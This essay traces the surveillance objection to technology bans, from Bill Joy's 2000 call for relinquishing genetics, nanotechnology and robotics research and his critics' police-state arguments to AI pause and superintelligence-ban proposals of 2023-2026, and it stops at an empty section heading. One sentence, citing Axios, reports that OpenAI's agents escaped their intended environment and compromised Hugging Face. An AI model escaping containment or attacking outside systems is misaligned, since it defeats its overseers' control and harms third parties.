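# The surveillance objection to technology bans: from Bill Joy's relinquishment in 2000 to AI pauses after 2023

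## What was to be given up in 2000, and what is to be paused since 2023

The surveillance objection to banning dangerous technologies is that a government could enforce a ban only by watching and coercing people on a totalitarian scale. Critics made this argument in 2000 against Bill Joy, an American computer scientist who wanted humanity to give up certain work in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. Since 2023, critics have made it again against proposals to halt or cap the training of more capable artificial intelligence (AI). The strength of the objection depends on what a proposal forbids, for how long, and who has to obey, and the proposals differ a good deal on all three.

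### Joy and the three technologies

Joy belonged to the industry he wanted to restrain. He co-founded the computer maker Sun Microsystems, was its chief scientist and, as Karin (2000) noted, had co-chaired the US President's Information Technology Advisory Committee. Software he wrote as a graduate student grew into the Berkeley version of the Unix operating system, and he later helped create the programming language Java.

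In *Why the future doesn't need us*, published in Wired magazine in April 2000, Joy (2000) traced his alarm to a conversation in a hotel bar in autumn 1998 with Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who expected people to merge with intelligent machines and come close to immortality. Joy had thought sentient robots were science fiction. Kurzweil's record as an inventor made him doubt this, and so did progress in molecular electronics, which makes circuit elements out of single molecules. He had assumed that computer chips would stop improving steadily around 2010, but this progress persuaded him that they could keep improving for another thirty years. He reckoned that by 2030 industry would be building machines a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000, which he took to be roughly human-level computing power.

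Joy grouped the technologies that worried him as genetics, nanotechnology and robotics (GNR), and included machine intelligence under robotics. They have self-replication in common. Unlike a bomb, which goes off once, an organism or machine that copies itself can keep spreading after its maker has lost control of it.

In genetics, Joy feared that someone might design a contagious disease to kill selectively, like the one in Frank Herbert's novel *The White Plague*. In nanotechnology, he feared assemblers, hypothetical machines that would build products molecule by molecule. Eric Drexler, whose book *Engines of Creation* had introduced Joy to the idea, had warned that artificial "bacteria" might outcompete real ones and reduce the biosphere to dust within days, an outcome that people in the field nicknamed gray goo. In robotics, Joy thought it a small step from one intelligent robot to a species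 of robots making evolved copies of themselves, and he took seriously the roboticist Hans Moravec's expectation that such a species would succeed humans. On the computer networks Joy had worked on for 25 years, runaway copying could at worst disable a machine or bring down a service, whereas self-copying GNR technologies would do damage in the physical world.

He also expected individuals and small groups to be able to cause that damage, since GNR work would require knowledge but neither large facilities nor rare materials such as uranium. He called the result "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". Governments had developed nuclear, biological and chemical weapons largely in their own laboratories, while companies were pursuing GNR for profit and in competition with one another. Joy granted that the same technologies might also cure most diseases and lengthen the average life considerably.

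### What Joy asked for, and how he meant to enforce it

Joy considered alternatives to relinquishment and rejected them. Colonising space would leave most people behind, and the danger might follow the colonists. Defensive shields would come too late, and their side effects would be at least as dangerous as the threats they guarded against. The nanotechnological immune system that Drexler had proposed for the biosphere, for example, might attack the biosphere itself.

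That left what Joy called relinquishment, which meant limiting the development of technologies judged too dangerous, by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. This went further than a weapons ban, which forbids people to make or keep weapons. Joy wanted the limits to start earlier, with what researchers try to find out.

Joy's model was arms control, chiefly the 1972 convention on biological weapons and the 1993 convention on chemical weapons, but he did not list the research to be forbidden. He wrote of relinquishing "certain" GNR technologies and evidently did not mean all of them, since he called golden rice, a crop engineered to contain vitamin A, probably a good thing if its developers took proper care. He left open where to draw the line because he thought humanity would first have to agree on what it wanted. He did not say how long the limits should last or who should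 enforce them, and he proposed no penalties. The practical steps he reported were modest. He had raised the subject at Aspen Institute events and suggested that the American Academy of Arts and Sciences take it up alongside its work with the Pugwash Conferences, a long-running series of meetings on arms control.

Joy was more definite about enforcement, though his plan fills only a few paragraphs. He wanted a verification regime like the one for biological weapons, but "on an unprecedented scale", because so many companies would be doing the work. Inspectors would have to search cyberspace as well as physical sites. Because these inspections would expose trade secrets, he suggested new intellectual property protections to make companies accept them. Scientists and engineers would adopt a strong code of conduct like the Hippocratic oath and blow the whistle when necessary, even at great personal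 sacrifice.

Joy argued that the difficulty of verifying relinquishment is directly proportional to the difficulty of telling relinquished work from legitimate work. By that rule, relinquishment of GNR technologies would be very hard to verify, because he also held that they do not divide clearly into commercial and military uses. He still called the problem solvable, citing the work governments had already done for the biological weapons treaty and other treaties.

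Joy acknowledged that verification on this scale would inevitably bring the need to protect everyone into conflict with individual privacy and companies' wish to keep their information to themselves, and he expected strong resistance to "this loss of privacy and freedom of action". The critics who soon accused him of inviting a police state were expanding on a loss he had already conceded, but he had not said how large it would be. If inspectors visited only company laboratories, the loss might resemble that in other regulated industries. But Joy also believed that individuals could do the damage with knowledge alone, and inspections of company laboratories would not catch them. He did not reconcile these two parts of the essay. The Register's March 2000 summary, *Sun scientist Joy on the future that doesn't need us*, remarked that his verification regime did not seem very practical, but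 did not mention tyranny.

### The proposals on AI

The AI proposals since 2023 range from a one-sentence statement to a bill with prison terms. Several of them depend on compute, the computing hardware and operations that developers use to train or run an AI system.

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (22 March 2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest language model, for at least six months. The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. Nine days later, the institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, clarified the scope in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). It said that AI research in general could continue, that people could keep using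 products already on the market, and that the request concerned a very small pool of developers. A threshold in training compute could define "more powerful". The signatories also wanted new authorities that would outlast the pause and track highly capable systems and large pools of computing power.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been warning the industry about AI for about twenty years, thought six months was far too short. In a TIME article that same month, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, Yudkowsky (2023) demanded an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. States would shut down the large clusters of GPUs, the chips on which developers train AI, and track every GPU sold. They would also cap training compute and lower the cap over the years, because better algorithms get more out of the same hardware. If a country outside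 the agreement built a cluster, the others should be willing to destroy it by airstrike, and nuclear powers should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to prevent large training runs. Yudkowsky guessed that making superhuman AI safe could take thirty years or more, so the moratorium could last for decades.

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* followed on 22 October 2025. Its signatories, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and Donald Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public buy-in and broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable. The institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026; the institute's website dates it after the launch), defined superintelligence as AI that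 can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The statement does not specify who would enforce the prohibition or how.

The signatories disagreed about what they had signed. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, whom Hardin quoted, described it as a demand for adequate safety measures and "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, presented it as an unequivocal call for a global ban, unlike the temporary pause proposed in 2023. Both readings are possible because the prohibition would be lifted only under certain conditions, which developers may never be able to meet.

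Andrea Miotti, founder of the campaign group ControlAI, supplied some of the missing details on enforcement in an article for Persuasion in June 2026. He wanted the United States to prohibit superintelligence at home and to build an international agreement on the principle of "trust but verify". Each member country would police its own territory, and together they would use export controls, sanctions and intelligence cooperation against anyone outside the agreement who tried to build superintelligence.

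In July 2026, people inside the industry made a more cautious request. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that 1,134 employees had signed the letter "Pacing the Frontier" at its launch. They worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other leading AI companies, and included chief executives. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, in which AI systems carry out AI research. In a passage quoted by Fortune (2026), they stated that the world currently lacks such tools. The letter would not forbid anything, and The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* pointed out that it does not call for a stop or a pause.

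The furthest-reaching proposal before a legislature is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont announced on 3 September 2026 with Representative Greg Casar of Texas. It would ban superintelligence permanently and halt development of the most advanced AI below that level until a new federal department is running and has set safety rules and a procedure for reviewing models. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) lists penalties of up to 20 years in prison for individuals and a "corporate death penalty", meaning forced dissolution, for companies. The department would monitor frontier systems throughout their life cycles and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence, while the government would seek international agreements and use export controls to stop development abroad. An Associated Press report, published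 by the Los Angeles Times on 23 September as *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), said the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

### Slowdown, moratorium, ban and cap

Newspapers and campaigners tend to call all of these a "pause", but the word covers at least four different things that need very different amounts of monitoring.

A slowdown can be voluntary. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused parts of its frontier-model development in the summer of 2026, after its agents had escaped their intended environment and compromised Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for an industry-wide slowdown with evaluators embedded in the companies, common safety standards and international cooperation.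 The surveillance objection hardly applies to such plans, because only those who agree to be monitored are monitored. They have a different weakness, which Gabriela Ramos, a former UNESCO official, raised in The Tribune's *Is Amodei's call for an AI pause self-serving*. She argued that companies should not be the only ones to judge the risks of products they profit from, and that government should provide the oversight. A slowdown can also be compulsory. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a proposal of August 2026, rests on the view that the US government could already require American companies to pace their work, with little setup time. That view is more confident than the one in the employees' letter, though the letter concerned the whole frontier and not only American companies.

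A temporary moratorium is a complete stop for a limited time. Enforcing one means watching those who could break it before it ends, and few developers could do so within six months. The Future of Life Institute argued in 2023 that six months was too short for anyone else to catch up with the leading developers. If so, the authorities would need to watch only those leaders. The argument is weaker when the moratorium ends after a particular event instead of on a set date. The temporary part of Sanders's bill would last until a department that does not yet exist has finished its rules, which could take years.

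The surveillance objection is strongest against an indefinite ban, which has to hold against people who are nowhere near the capability today and against cheaper methods that nobody has invented yet. A ban on superintelligence is also hard to enforce because it forbids a level of ability, which an inspector cannot see from outside a building. According to the summary MeriTalk quoted, Sanders's bill also prohibits systems that someone could "easily" modify to reach that level. Officials would probably have to examine the models themselves to judge this.

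A compute cap limits an input to AI development. Inspectors would count chips and measure training runs, and could leave alone what researchers read, write or discuss. A cap can enforce a six-month moratorium or a permanent ban. Yudkowsky proposed one as part of an indefinite ban, with a ceiling that would fall year by year and so cover smaller and smaller computers. Joy's relinquishment also had no end date, but he proposed no input that inspectors could measure. He wanted to limit knowledge, and left the question of which knowledge to later discussion.

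## The surveillance objection to Bill Joy's proposal, 2000 to 2001

Joy had not said which knowledge people should give up or who would make them do it. His critics imagined how a ban would be enforced, and several described a police state. This accusation was circulating within weeks of the essay, but it took about a year to become an argument with stated reasons. By then there were two arguments, with different premises and different weak points.

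### From an accusation to an argument

The earliest worry was about how other people would use Joy's essay. On 15 March 2000 Peter Trei, of the computer security firm RSA Security, urged readers of the Politech mailing list to take Joy seriously. In *Bill Joy suggests limits to freedom and research*, Trei (2000) also called the essay "manna from heaven" for anyone who wanted tighter central control over people, and predicted that opponents of privacy and anonymity would cite it. He did not claim that relinquishment itself required such control.

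In April 2000, *bill joy killjoy*, a column on the religion website Beliefnet, argued that controls on dangerous technologies would have to be global and could work in principle, but that making them work might take massive intrusions on privacy and civil liberty. The columnist named a world police state as one of the dangers, but applauded Joy for drawing attention to biological agents.

Max More, a philosopher, was president of the Extropy Institute, a think tank for transhumanists, who want to use technology to extend human life and abilities. The institute published his reply to Joy, *Embrace, Don’t Relinquish, the Future* (2000), on 7 May. More argued at length that relinquishment was unworkable and "ethically appalling". In a parenthesis he added that in practice it would lead to authoritarian control and still not achieve its purpose, but he left this third reason for a separate response.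 *Extropy Institute responds to Bill Joy* (More 2000), a press release issued eleven days later, repeated only that relinquishment would not help people survive and was unethical. It is unclear whether More ever wrote the separate response.

Part of the third reason appeared in the May essay anyway. More wrote that coercive enforcement would turn Joy's idea from a utopian fantasy into a "frightening dystopia". He added that Joy should have said explicitly that past rulers had limited knowledge by burning books, forbidding people to read dangerous ideas and putting science under state control. More did not explain why inspections modelled on arms control would require such measures.

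Others used stronger language that spring without adding much reasoning. Tihamer Toth-Fejel, an engineer who had written his master's thesis on self-replicating automata, answered Joy almost line by line on 20 May in *Why the future needs Bill Joy* (2000). He argued that anyone who tried to stamp out human curiosity would be attempting a social reconstruction that would make Stalin's look amateurish. He also asked how Joy could guarantee that nobody else would build the forbidden machines "without turning into a wolf yourself". On 10 June a contributor to a mailing list of technology enthusiasts posted extracts from an article, without naming its author, under the heading *Article critiquing Bill Joy* (2000). The article's author claimed that bans on research had no chance of success and would need "a global police state even to fail plausibly". The contributor thought the article was a good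 summary but nothing very new to the list's readers, so the charge was probably already familiar to them.

Wired readers were friendlier. The magazine's July issue carried about ten pages of responses from 85 of them. *Responses to Joy in Wired* (2000), another mailing-list post, reported with disappointment that most were generally favourable. One response came from the science fiction author Vernor Vinge, who wrote that kinds of relinquishment requiring "nonrelinquished enforcement" were probably bad. He seems to have meant that the enforcers would have to keep the technology they took away from everyone else. If so, he was worried about who would hold the power rather than how many people they would watch, but his four-sentence response did not develop the point.

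### The argument from dispersion

In March 2001 two writers finally explained why a ban would need a police state. George Gilder, a technology writer, had hosted the conference at which Joy met Kurzweil in 1998. He and Richard Vigilante argued in The American Spectator that if anyone could do GNR work in a basement, the state would have to watch everyone beforehand. Set out in full, the argument runs:

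1. Anyone with the right knowledge and common equipment could do the banned work. (This is the dispersion premise.)
2. A single success could do irreparable harm, so the state has to prevent the work and cannot rely on punishing it afterwards.
3. The state cannot tell in advance who will attempt it.
4. The state therefore has to watch everyone and be ready to stop them.
5. A state that does this is totalitarian.

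The law professor Glenn Reynolds and the policy analyst Dave Kopel had already used the dispersion premise against Joy, to argue that a ban would fail. In *Wait a Nano-Second…* (Reynolds and Kopel, 2000), published by National Review Online in July, they argued that outlaws would continue nanotechnology research if governments forbade it, because people could do it in secret, on small budgets and in places that are hard to spot. Gilder and Vigilante started from much the same premise but asked what a government would have to do to make the ban succeed.

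Joy could hardly reject the objection's premise, because his own essay claimed that knowledge alone would be enough to cause mass destruction. He put it more strongly in a later interview with Casey Walker, saying that disaster could come "really, from anyone", by accident or on purpose. Reason magazine read him the same way and contrasted the new technologies with nuclear bombs, which governments could more easily restrict to a small group of approved scientists and engineers.

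It is less clear that the premise was true. Nobody could build gray goo in a basement in 2000. Toth-Fejel pointed out that nobody had even built a working version of the self-replicating machine that John von Neumann had modelled half a century earlier. Kurzweil (2000) thought Joy's dangers were real, but in *Promise and Peril*, a rebuttal written that October for the magazine *Interactive Week*, he put self-copying nanomachines at least one decade away and probably more than two. The nearer danger was a designed pathogen, and he expected the means to make one to exist soon in "a routine biotechnology laboratory". A government can list, license and inspect laboratories, which is a far smaller job than watching every home.

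The premise also describes the world after the dangerous technology exists, and Joy wanted to act before that. He wrote that ideas can be copied freely and cannot be taken back, which is a reason to stop dangerous knowledge from arising. If the first working assembler took well-equipped research groups years of effort, inspectors could concentrate on those groups and leave everyone else alone. But Joy himself weakened this defence by warning that the last step might not be as large and hard as it had been in the Manhattan Project, and that a breakthrough to self-replication in the wild could come suddenly. If so, inspectors would not know in time which group to watch.

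The second premise depends on whether defences work. Police in free countries mostly act after a crime, which is no use against an organism that keeps spreading. Kurzweil thought defences would cope, and offered computer viruses as a test case. He estimated that the damage they did was well under a tenth of one percent of the benefit people got from computers and networks, and he credited an "immune system" of protective software that had grown up in response. He conceded that computer viruses rarely kill anyone, but expected a far more intense response to ones that might. If he was right, a state could survive a few successful attempts and would not need to watch everyone. Joy had ruled out defences as too slow and too dangerous, so he had to accept the second premise. Critics who trusted defences could use it to show that Joy's position led to tyranny, but not that every ban does.

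Joy's answer to the third premise was that scientists would report one another. That could expose a team, in which several people know what the work is for, but someone working alone has no colleagues to report them. The premise therefore holds for lone workers, unless their work needs material or equipment that a government can trace.

The last step of the argument, from watching everyone to totalitarian rule, leaves out what officials may do with what they see. Kurzweil mentioned in passing that American intelligence agencies already used automated word spotting on a substantial flow of telephone calls, and few people would have called the United States totalitarian in 2000. Although Toth-Fejel invoked Stalin, he also recommended David Brin's book *The Transparent Society* as essential reading on verification. Brin proposes that citizens be able to watch the authorities as closely as the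 authorities watch them. Toth-Fejel expected many people to dislike the result, but it would not be a secret police. The conclusion follows only if governments with this much information would use it to control people in general, and not only to stop the banned work. That may well be likely, but it is a claim about politics and does not follow from the nature of GNR.

The strength of the objection also depends on how well the ban has to work. If one failure would end the human species, the state needs complete surveillance, and the argument from dispersion is strong. A ban meant only to slow development could tolerate some evasion. In his letter in *Responses to Joy in Wired*, Kurzweil recommended giving up a few specific dangerous designs because this would give people more time to develop defences, even though it would not solve the problem. A wider ban could offer the same modest benefit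 with less than total surveillance. Joy could not easily accept that, since he feared extinction and did not believe that defences would arrive in time.

### The argument from inseparability

Kurzweil came to the surveillance objection later than More and through a different argument. In October 2000 he distinguished levels of relinquishment. Ted Kaczynski, the mathematician who had killed three people with his bombs as the Unabomber, wanted to give up all technology. Joy, as Kurzweil read him, wanted to give up whole fields such as nanotechnology. A narrower option was to give up particular designs. Kurzweil rejected giving up whole fields because he thought technology's good and bad results were too entangled. He quoted Kaczynski on this point, though he disagreed with him about whether the good outweighs the bad. Kaczynski had written that nobody can keep the good parts of technology and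 discard the rest, because medicine, for example, depends on progress in chemistry, physics, biology and computer science, and on a rich society to pay for the equipment. Kurzweil added that nanotechnology was simply where the long trend towards smaller devices was heading, and that it was advancing through a great many separate projects, with no central programme that anyone could cancel.

He did not conclude in October 2000 that a ban would bring tyranny. He concluded that it would push the work underground, where terrorists and other irresponsible people would have a monopoly on the expertise. He repeated this in a letter to Technology Review, which printed it with a rejoinder from the computer scientist Michael Dertouzos. There too, in Kurzweil and Dertouzos, in *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos*, he described giving up nanotechnology as "untenable" and said nothing of totalitarianism. He took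 that step in his 2001 reply to Gilder and Vigilante, where he argued that avoiding the dangers would mean giving up nearly all technology and that only a totalitarian system could bring this about. With the reasoning of October 2000 filled in, the argument is:

1. Dangerous and beneficial work in GNR use the same knowledge and tools. (This is the inseparability premise.)
2. A ban that removed the dangers would therefore remove the benefits too, and because technologies depend on one another it would spread to nearly all technology.
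3. People, companies and countries will not give up nearly all technology voluntarily.
4. Only a totalitarian system could force them to.

Gilder and Vigilante expected the state to treat everybody as a possible culprit. Kurzweil thought it would have to coerce everybody because everybody wants what technology provides, such as medicine and income. His argument would hold even if all GNR work took place in ten large, visible factories rather than in basements.

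Joy accepted part of the inseparability premise, since he saw no clear division between commercial and military GNR work. But Kurzweil himself did not accept all of it. He endorsed a guideline under which nanotechnologists would give up machines that can replicate in a natural environment but develop the rest of the field, which is possible only if people can tell the dangerous designs from the others. On his account, then, danger and benefit are inseparable in a field as a whole, but people can separate them, at least in nanotechnology, by choosing among designs.

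Narrowing the ban does not save Joy's proposal, because someone with the whole field's tools can still build the forbidden design. Although More favoured voluntary rules of this sort, he wrote that "less cautious or less benevolent developers" would refuse to follow them. To stop those developers, a government would have to find them among all the people doing similar work for good purposes, which brings back the problem of dispersion. A narrow ban may therefore avoid Kurzweil's objection but still face Gilder and Vigilante's.

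The second premise overstates how much technologies depend on one another. Medicine needs chemistry, as Kaczynski wrote, but chemistry would survive if doctors gave up a particular kind of medicine. Giving up a basic science would damage everything built on it, but a ban on one advanced application need not spread to other technologies. Joy wanted to keep golden rice while stopping work that could lead to a designed plague. The two share many laboratory techniques, so such a ban would be hard to enforce, but it would not require giving up nearly all technology.

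People would refuse to give up nearly all technology, as the third premise claims, and it is hard to see how anything but extreme force could make them. For smaller bans, the fourth premise is doubtful. The unnamed writer quoted in *Article critiquing Bill Joy* gave a counterexample while trying to show the harm a ban can do. Britain, he wrote, was so worried about high explosives in 1875 that it barred all private experiments with explosives and rockets, and as a result German missiles later fell on London rather than British missiles on Germany. If his history is right, a parliamentary state enforced a ban on a line of research for decades without becoming a police state. However, Joy's ban would have to cover every country, not just one.

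### Whether the conclusion reaches what Joy proposed

Kurzweil concluded that avoiding the dangers altogether would require giving up nearly all technology, but he conceded in his 2001 reply that Joy had not asked for so much. Joy had written of relinquishing only "certain" GNR technologies. Kurzweil had already narrowed the disagreement in October 2000, when he wrote that both men thought technology should progress and that they differed, if at all, on "the granularity of relinquishment". Joy was making a similar point that autumn. According to a Wired report relayed by the Foresight Institute, Drexler's nanotechnology organisation, some people had misinterpreted Joy's arguments as a call for a ban. In its headline, the institute described Joy as advocating "common sense, not banning research".

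Kurzweil's conclusion doesn't accurately describe Joy's plan, but it still has some use as a dilemma. Giving up only a few things would leave most of the knowledge in place, along with the danger Joy described, but giving up enough to remove the danger would require the totalitarian system. The dilemma has force because Joy thought the danger could include extinction, and he offered relinquishment as the only realistic alternative.

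The dilemma works, though, only if there is no useful ban between one that covers a few designs and one that covers nearly everything. Kurzweil did not show this, and his own proposals lie in between, since he combined fine-grained relinquishment with regulation, technical defences and police surveillance. Joy did not show that a useful middle option exists, either. Toth-Fejel asked him, "What exactly are the choices?", and the essay has no answer. Because Joy never specified what he would ban, nobody could work out how much surveillance enforcing the ban would take. Gilder and Vigilante's argument is harder for Joy to answer, because it depends on who is able to do the banned work and applies to a narrow ban as well as a wide one.

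### Four objections that accompany this one

Joy's critics usually made several complaints at once, and the others can be true where the surveillance objection is false.

The most common objection was that the ban would fail. The Register, for example, doubted that verification was practical. According to More, the world's six billion people would never agree to give up technologies with such large medical, material and military benefits. He added that governments had failed to stop nuclear weapons from spreading, even though these are terrifying and relatively easy to detect. If he was right, relinquishment would be pointless, but it might not make anyone less free.

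Critics also argued that responsible people would obey a ban and leave the technology to those who did not. Max More compared relinquishment by one side to unilateral disarmament. Foresight Institute's *dangers of nanotech relinquishment* quotes Reynolds, who sat on the institute's board, arguing that Joy's limits might slow protective technologies and so lengthen the period of vulnerability. The best evidence came from Reynolds and Kopel's article, which drew on Ed Regis's history of biological warfare. Joy had called America's abandonment of biological weapons a "shining example" of relinquishment. Reynolds and Kopel replied that both superpowers had given these weapons a low priority before the 1972 convention banned them. Afterwards the Soviet Union, expecting the Americans to comply, greatly expanded its programme and built up large stocks of smallpox.

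That example badly weakens Joy's model, but it does not support the surveillance objection. The 1972 convention has no inspection body, so the Soviet programme shows what can happen when nobody verifies compliance with a ban. Someone who accepts the example might reasonably ask for more inspection. The disarmament complaint therefore makes a weakly enforced ban harder to defend, whereas the surveillance objection applies to bans that are strongly enforced.

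More and Kurzweil also objected that relinquishment would lead to avoidable deaths. More called ageing and death a "serial extinction" of humanity and thought it unforgivable to hold back work that might end it. Kurzweil asked whether anyone would tell millions of cancer patients that researchers were cancelling all bioengineered treatments because somebody might misuse the same methods. The economic objection came mainly from Kurzweil, who wrote that giving up technological progress would be "economic suicide for individuals, companies and nations". Both harms would occur even if everyone complied willingly and no laboratories were inspected. Their size depends on how much Joy wanted to give up, and Kurzweil assumed in his examples that it was a great deal.

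### Authoritarian and still a failure

More combined two of these complaints in a parenthesis, writing that relinquishment "would result in authoritarian control while still failing to achieve its purpose". The unnamed writer of June 2000 also combined them in his line about a police state that fails. The Beliefnet columnist had treated oppression as something the world might have to accept in exchange for controls that work, whereas More expected the controls to bring oppression and still fail.

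The two halves are compatible, because a government can oppress people and still fail to get what it wants. Both follow from the dispersion premise, since the more people who can do the banned work, the more people a government has to watch and the more likely it is to miss one. Where the work needs large, rare facilities, a government can enforce the ban with little intrusion.

However, a ban's failure would lead to a police state only if governments responded by tightening control. They might instead give up or tolerate a ban that only partly works. More's evidence for failure fits these outcomes better, since nuclear weapons spread despite controls and no worldwide authoritarian system arose to stop them. The unnamed writer's examples, the attempts to control nuclear research in Iraq and North Korea, are also cases of a ban failing without leading to a police state. Joy's critics might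 reply that a designed plague would frighten governments more than another country's bomb does, and that frightened governments do not give up. That is plausible, but neither writer argued it.

The combination also changes what a supporter of a ban has to answer. Joy could reply to the Beliefnet version that survival is worth a great loss of privacy. He had in effect said so already, when he accepted a conflict between privacy and the need to protect everyone. That reply does not answer More, because a ban that fails would not ensure survival, however much privacy people gave up.

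Kurzweil ended up close to More's position. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he wrote that only a worldwide totalitarian system that gave up the idea of progress could stop these technologies from advancing, and that even such a system would probably fail to avert the dangers, because underground work would favour destructive uses. This combined the underground argument of October 2000 with the totalitarian argument of 2001. Kurzweil thought such a system was unlikely to arise because knowledge was becoming less centralised, which favoured democracy. The same spread of knowledge had alarmed Joy, who thought it gave individuals the power to do enormous harm.

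## The same objection to AI pauses, 2023 to 2026

Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, gave the fullest statement of the surveillance objection to AI pauses in September 2023, six months after the Future of Life Institute's open letter. He was taking part in an online debate among effective altruists, people who try to work out how to do the most good, many of whom worry about AI. He argued that a short pause could become indefinite, that an indefinite pause would need worldwide enforcement, and that the enforcement would probably amount to a global police state.

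Barnett made this charge against legal restrictions that would delay advanced AI by more than ten years and have no fixed end date. He defined advanced AI as systems that can cheaply do nearly all human intellectual work. He thought there was a 10% to 50% chance that society would impose such restrictions. He did not make the charge against short pauses, whose benefits and drawbacks he was unsure about.

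### How a short pause could become indefinite

Barnett thought governments might write an indefinite ban into law, extend a temporary one, or regulate AI so strictly that nobody could develop it. His example of an extension was Germany's moratorium on nuclear energy after the 2011 Fukushima accident. The government meant it to last three months, but it became part of a plan to close all the country's nuclear plants. His example of strict regulation was American nuclear power, whose capacity has hardly grown since 1990 although building plants is still legal. One reader objected that his evidence for blaming the regulators came from a single author with a stake in the industry.

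Barnett expected governments to extend a temporary AI pause by default, for two reasons. First, if they waited for developers to prove that their systems were safe, they might wait forever, because the most worrying systems are those that could hide their intentions even under close examination. He doubted that anyone could meet this standard within decades. Second, computing power would keep getting cheaper during the pause, so developers could train far more capable systems as soon as it ended, a problem known in the field as an overhang. A longer pause would mean a bigger jump, and governments that saw the jump coming might not dare to allow it.

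In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) described how delay could become endless even without a safety standard. People who have to take a frightening step tend to put it off day after day. The people in charge may also always be fairly young and healthy, and so have personal reasons to wait. Bostrom thought competition would probably prevent endless delay, but he was more concerned about a single international body with broad discretion over timing.

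Nora Belrose, a machine-learning researcher who opposed a pause in the same 2023 debate, expected political pressure in the other direction. She thought a realistic pause would cover only some countries. As the others caught up, the pausing countries would face growing pressure to resume development, and would probably do so in a hurry. If she was right, only a pause that covered nearly everyone could last indefinitely. Barnett's first step would then depend on his second, because governments could keep extending a pause for decades only if they could already enforce it across borders.

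Joy's critics did not need this step because relinquishment had no end date, but some AI proposals do have one. In autumn 2026 the philosopher Wesley Holliday explained in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* how manufacturers could switch, perhaps for ten years, from making chips that can train new frontier models to making chips that only run existing ones. A fixed ten-year term falls just outside Barnett's definition. But if nobody could show after ten years that more capable systems were safe, Barnett's reasons for expecting an extension would apply to this pause too.

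### Why an indefinite pause would need worldwide enforcement

Barnett compared countries that might break a pause to tax havens. Most governments want to keep taxes on capital reasonably high, but some countries gain by charging less. Repeated international efforts have not stopped them. A country that developed advanced AI while others held back would gain much more. Barnett thought it might become richer than the rest of the world combined within a decade. He concluded that a long pause would probably take a world government, and that creating one might mean war with countries that refused to join.

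This explains why someone would have to police states. Barnett thought individuals would have to be policed too, because AI training keeps getting cheaper. He inferred from the researcher Joseph Carlsmith's median estimate of the brain's computing power that about 10^24 FLOP (single arithmetic operations) should eventually be enough to train a human-level AI. That much computation cost around $1 million in 2023. Anyone could then copy the trained system cheaply, and it might be small enough for consumer devices, since the brain runs on 12 watts. When a reader pointed out that this assumes training methods as good as human learning, Barnett replied that he had only said "eventually".

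Barnett noted that the price of computing had halved roughly every two to three years since 1945. Even if an international ban raised the cost of hardware by 1,000%, ordinary progress could cancel the increase in about a decade. Better algorithms might cut costs faster. He cited an estimate by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in computer vision halved about every nine months. If that rate held for ten years, the compute needed would fall about ten-thousandfold, although the estimate is very uncertain and covers only one field.

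Governments could slow hardware progress by restricting chip production, but algorithms improve through small experiments and published ideas. Stopping algorithmic progress would mean monitoring researchers everywhere and suppressing what most people consider free speech. Barnett thought a global police state was plausibly the only way to keep an indefinite pause going for more than a few decades, though he called this conclusion uncertain.

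Barnett's argument turns the dispersion premise of 2000 into a forecast. Gilder and Vigilante supposed that anyone could do GNR work in a basement. Barnett's argument is compatible with only a few companies being able to train frontier AI today, as long as many more people will be able to do it later. It is stronger against longer pauses and has almost no force against a six-month one. The economist Robin Hanson made a related argument in 2026.

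Barnett's readers suggested less alarming ways to maintain a pause. One thought that if AI had hardly changed by 2230, the most likely explanation would be strong norms against building it, together with treaties and monitoring aimed at hardware. Greg Colbourn, who supports a pause, expected a taboo like the one against human cloning. He thought governments would at first need to ban only huge concentrations of chips. Better algorithms would later force them to lower the limit a long way, but by then they would probably have stopped hardware development too, so ordinary computer users would notice nothing for years.

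Barnett replied that cloning a single person might cost tens of millions of dollars, whereas one rich person could pay to train an AI once and everyone could then copy it. He also doubted that people would come to feel disgust at software or at chips they use for video games. Another reader thought dictators would treat superintelligence like a biological weapon, which endangers whoever makes it. Barnett answered that dictators take large risks to gain power and that a single country could break the consensus.

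Colbourn's reply is better on hardware than on algorithms. Training gets cheaper through better chips and better algorithms. Governments could freeze chip development at the factories, but to stop progress in algorithms they would also have to control research, which raises Barnett's worry about free speech. The outcome depends on how far better algorithms can make up for a lack of hardware, which neither man settled.

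One critic of draconian AI controls, who had advised the US government on restricting exports of AI chips, also applied the inseparability premise to hardware. In large quantities, uranium has two main uses, bombs and electricity, so inspectors can monitor the uranium without monitoring everyone who uses electricity. AI chips have a great many legitimate uses, so the critic thought governments could not severely control the supply without intruding on the privacy and freedom of people and industries in general. The critic had spent months looking for a technical method that would identify only the most dangerous uses, and concluded that there was probably none.

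Belrose applied the same premise to research. She thought work on making AI safe was almost inseparable from work on making it more capable, so a pause would hold back both. This is a reason to think a pause would do little good, but it does not imply that a pause would require surveillance.

### The power of whoever enforces the pause

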